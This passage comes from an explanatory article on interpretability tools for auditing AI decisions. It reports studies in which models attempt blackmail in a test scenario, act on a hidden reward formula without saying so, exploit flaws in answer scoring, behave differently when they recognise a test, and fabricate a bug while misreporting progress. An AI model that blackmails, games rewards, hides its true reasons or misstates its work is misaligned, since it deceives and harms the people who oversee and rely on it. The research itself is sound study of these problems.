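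Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion, such as rewriting test prompts to look more realistic. The measured rate generally moved in the expected direction. The rates are useful for comparing conditions, but not as absolute numbers, because the researchers flagged a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test. The method can also miss thoughts that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, it detected suspicion less often than the model wrote it down.

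In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure, and an attribution graph supported this. A lender's log would contain both figures, but not why they differed.

Editing a description provides stronger evidence than reading one. The researchers change some words, let the reconstructor turn both versions into states, and add the difference to the model's own state:

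Δ = ĥ(edited text) − ĥ(original text)

When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description of the model's internal state and adjusted the related words. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the whole state with one reconstructed from the edited description did not change the rhyme.

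In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model became much more likely to give an odd number. The edit did not add the word "odd" or any particular number, so it can't have worked just by making those words more likely. This makes the experiment better evidence than the rhyme example for the claim that the description captured something the model used.

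Anthropic also had AI agents investigate a model its researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in how developers score answers. Without access to the training data, agents using the new method identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents using other tools. When agents had access to the documents that had taught the model about these flaws, simply searching them worked well and the method's descriptions did not help.

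### Why good reconstruction does not make each sentence true

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Another attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not include it. An auditor can catch errors like these by reading the prompt, but cannot check a sentence about the model's reasoning this way.

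Training rewards the description as a whole, so a false sentence can remain if the others carry enough information. Suppose the verbaliser describes a state from the loan run in three sentences, with invented scores for the reconstruction:

| Text given to the reconstructor | Score |
|---|---|
| "A loan application is about to receive a decision. The debt ratio is above the cap. The applicant's district counts against them." | 0.70 |
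| Without the sentence on the debt ratio | 0.58 |
| Without the sentence on the district | 0.69 |

The district sentence adds almost nothing to the score. It may be false, or it may be true of a small part of the state that hardly affects the total. A false sentence can even improve the score. For example, naming the wrong district in the right city could still help the reconstructor produce a state typical of that city.

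Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this kind of deletion test on real descriptions. On average, removing a true claim worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for judging single claims. They also found that broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. These results come from claims about the input text, so they may not apply to claims about reasoning.

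The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it can make inferences of its own. If a state contains a postcode and a high probability of refusal, the verbaliser might link them because its training data included text about discrimination in lending, even if the loan model had not linked them. A score of 0.70 also leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, so a description that omits the postcode does not show that the loan model ignored it. An auditor could treat a sentence about the district as a reason to run a patching test, but not as a finding.

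### Representations the model can put into words

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a cheaper method that also allows more precise interventions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the state affects the network's final states, and average this over a thousand prompts. The result is a table of numbers, J, which gives the scores

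word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the model's own table for turning a final state into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging separates what a state could lead the model to say in general from what that state does in one prompt.

Each word corresponds to a direction in the activations, so researchers can swap one word for another without changing the rest of the state. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

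The same method shows that information can be present in a model's internal activity without affecting the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in a language that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, the lens listed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal activity. The model called the language French and named Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

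For a set of two-step questions, the researchers also built a probe for the unstated intermediate fact and split it into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the remainder changed it as predicted in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from acting through the first part. A method that captures most of the variation in a state can therefore miss the part that determines the answer, and this includes natural language autoencoders with high reconstruction scores.

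Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on the blackmail test. They removed 28 directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5. The model then stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. Recognising the test had therefore contributed to the good behaviour. But the model still refused in the other 167 runs, often stating that blackmail is wrong, so its ethical reasons seem to have been enough in most cases.

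For the loan, the lens might list "district" or "poor" just before the decision, and the auditor could remove the directions for those words and see whether the refusal rate fell. But the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes most postcodes. The model also does many tasks without the representations the lens finds. Suppressing the strongest of them severely impaired multi-step reasoning but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. A yes-or-no loan decision may be closer to those simpler tasks, so the postcode could influence it without the lens listing any related word.

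### Models that describe their own computation

If a model could reliably report its internal states, an auditor could ask it about them. Researchers test this by planting a state and checking whether the model reports it, much as a hint test plants a cause in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to those activations while it read the message. In most trials, the model named the planted word at the point in its reply where it was asked to report the thought, and the word did not appear earlier.

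This shows that a report can depend on an internal state. It's weaker evidence that the model noticed anything unusual, because the researchers wrote the start of its reply, which already claimed that it had detected a thought. Without a planted word, the model's most likely completion was "elephant". A model made to report a thought will name one even when none was planted, just as the loan model has to fill in its reason code.

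Other researchers train models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several from copies of Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by about 10%. The oracles also gave confident answers that were made up. A leading question such as "Did the postcode affect this?" may therefore produce a plausible answer that does not come from the activations.

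One way to test whether a model has special access to its own workings is to compare it with another model. If the other model, given the same past decisions, predicts a loan model's next decisions as well as the loan model does, the loan model's account of itself may rest on general knowledge about lending. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and *Would this change your answer?*, discussed earlier, report conflicting results, so it is unclear how much of an advantage models have over outsiders.

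A model may predict its own decisions better than an outside model can and still misstate what caused them. Suppose the loan model correctly predicts its decisions on 90 of 100 altered applications, and an outside model correctly predicts 75. The loan model could do this by processing each application as usual and reporting the result, in which case the postcode would affect its predictions the same way it affects its decisions. It could still give the debt ratio as the reason for all 100 decisions. The auditor therefore has to compare the factors the model names with the factors that change its decisions.

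Training a model's self-reports can also change the behaviour they describe. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that fitted the situation. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had fabricated a software bug and had to summarise its progress. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed directions for words related to ethics and reflection from the model's internal activity, the score rose to 0.22. A lender that trained its model to give better reasons might therefore change how it decides, and could not use the new model's explanations for refusals the old model made last year.

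### What an auditor needs, and why outsiders rarely have it

All of these methods except plain questioning require access to the network while it runs. An auditor needs three things for the loan:

- The weights of the version that made the decision. Probes, patches and lenses all work on activations, which an ordinary interface doesn't return.
- The exact context, including any saved notes and retrieved documents. A missing sentence can change the activations at every later position.
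- A re-run close enough to the original, which the auditor can confirm with the token-by-token check described earlier.

Small differences matter most for close decisions. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Opus 4.6's choice depended on details of the prompt and even on rounding in the arithmetic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the result did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. If a loan refusal is that close, an auditor who re-runs it may find a clear internal cause that played a smaller part in the original decision.

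These methods require very different amounts of computation. A Jacobian lens needs a thousand prompts and then one table of numbers per layer. Training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, took 1.5 days on 16 high-end GPUs. The autoencoder's description of each internal state is about 500 tokens long, so describing every state is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A loan application is short enough, but the transcripts from the July attack on Hugging Face often ran to millions of tokens.

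Outsiders can already do much of this testing on open-weight models. Anthropic's researchers have released training code and trained autoencoders for several of these models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small Jacobian lens example on an open model. A lender that runs an open-weight model and has kept the full context could let an auditor patch the model's internal states for the postcode and check the result against the stated reason.

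A lender that rents a closed-weight model has neither the weights nor the activations to give the auditor. Developers have commercial reasons to keep both private, since the weights are the product. Anthropic staff carried out the studies of Claude described here, and outsiders without access to the weights can't repeat the internal measurements. The lender could ask its provider to run the patching test on the two loan applications and report the result, but the applicant would have to rely on a company with an interest in that result.

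Investigators can also lose access to a model after an incident. OpenAI had deactivated the research model that most of the agents in the July attack ran on, so the outside investigators could not test the agents' stated motives against the model's activations.
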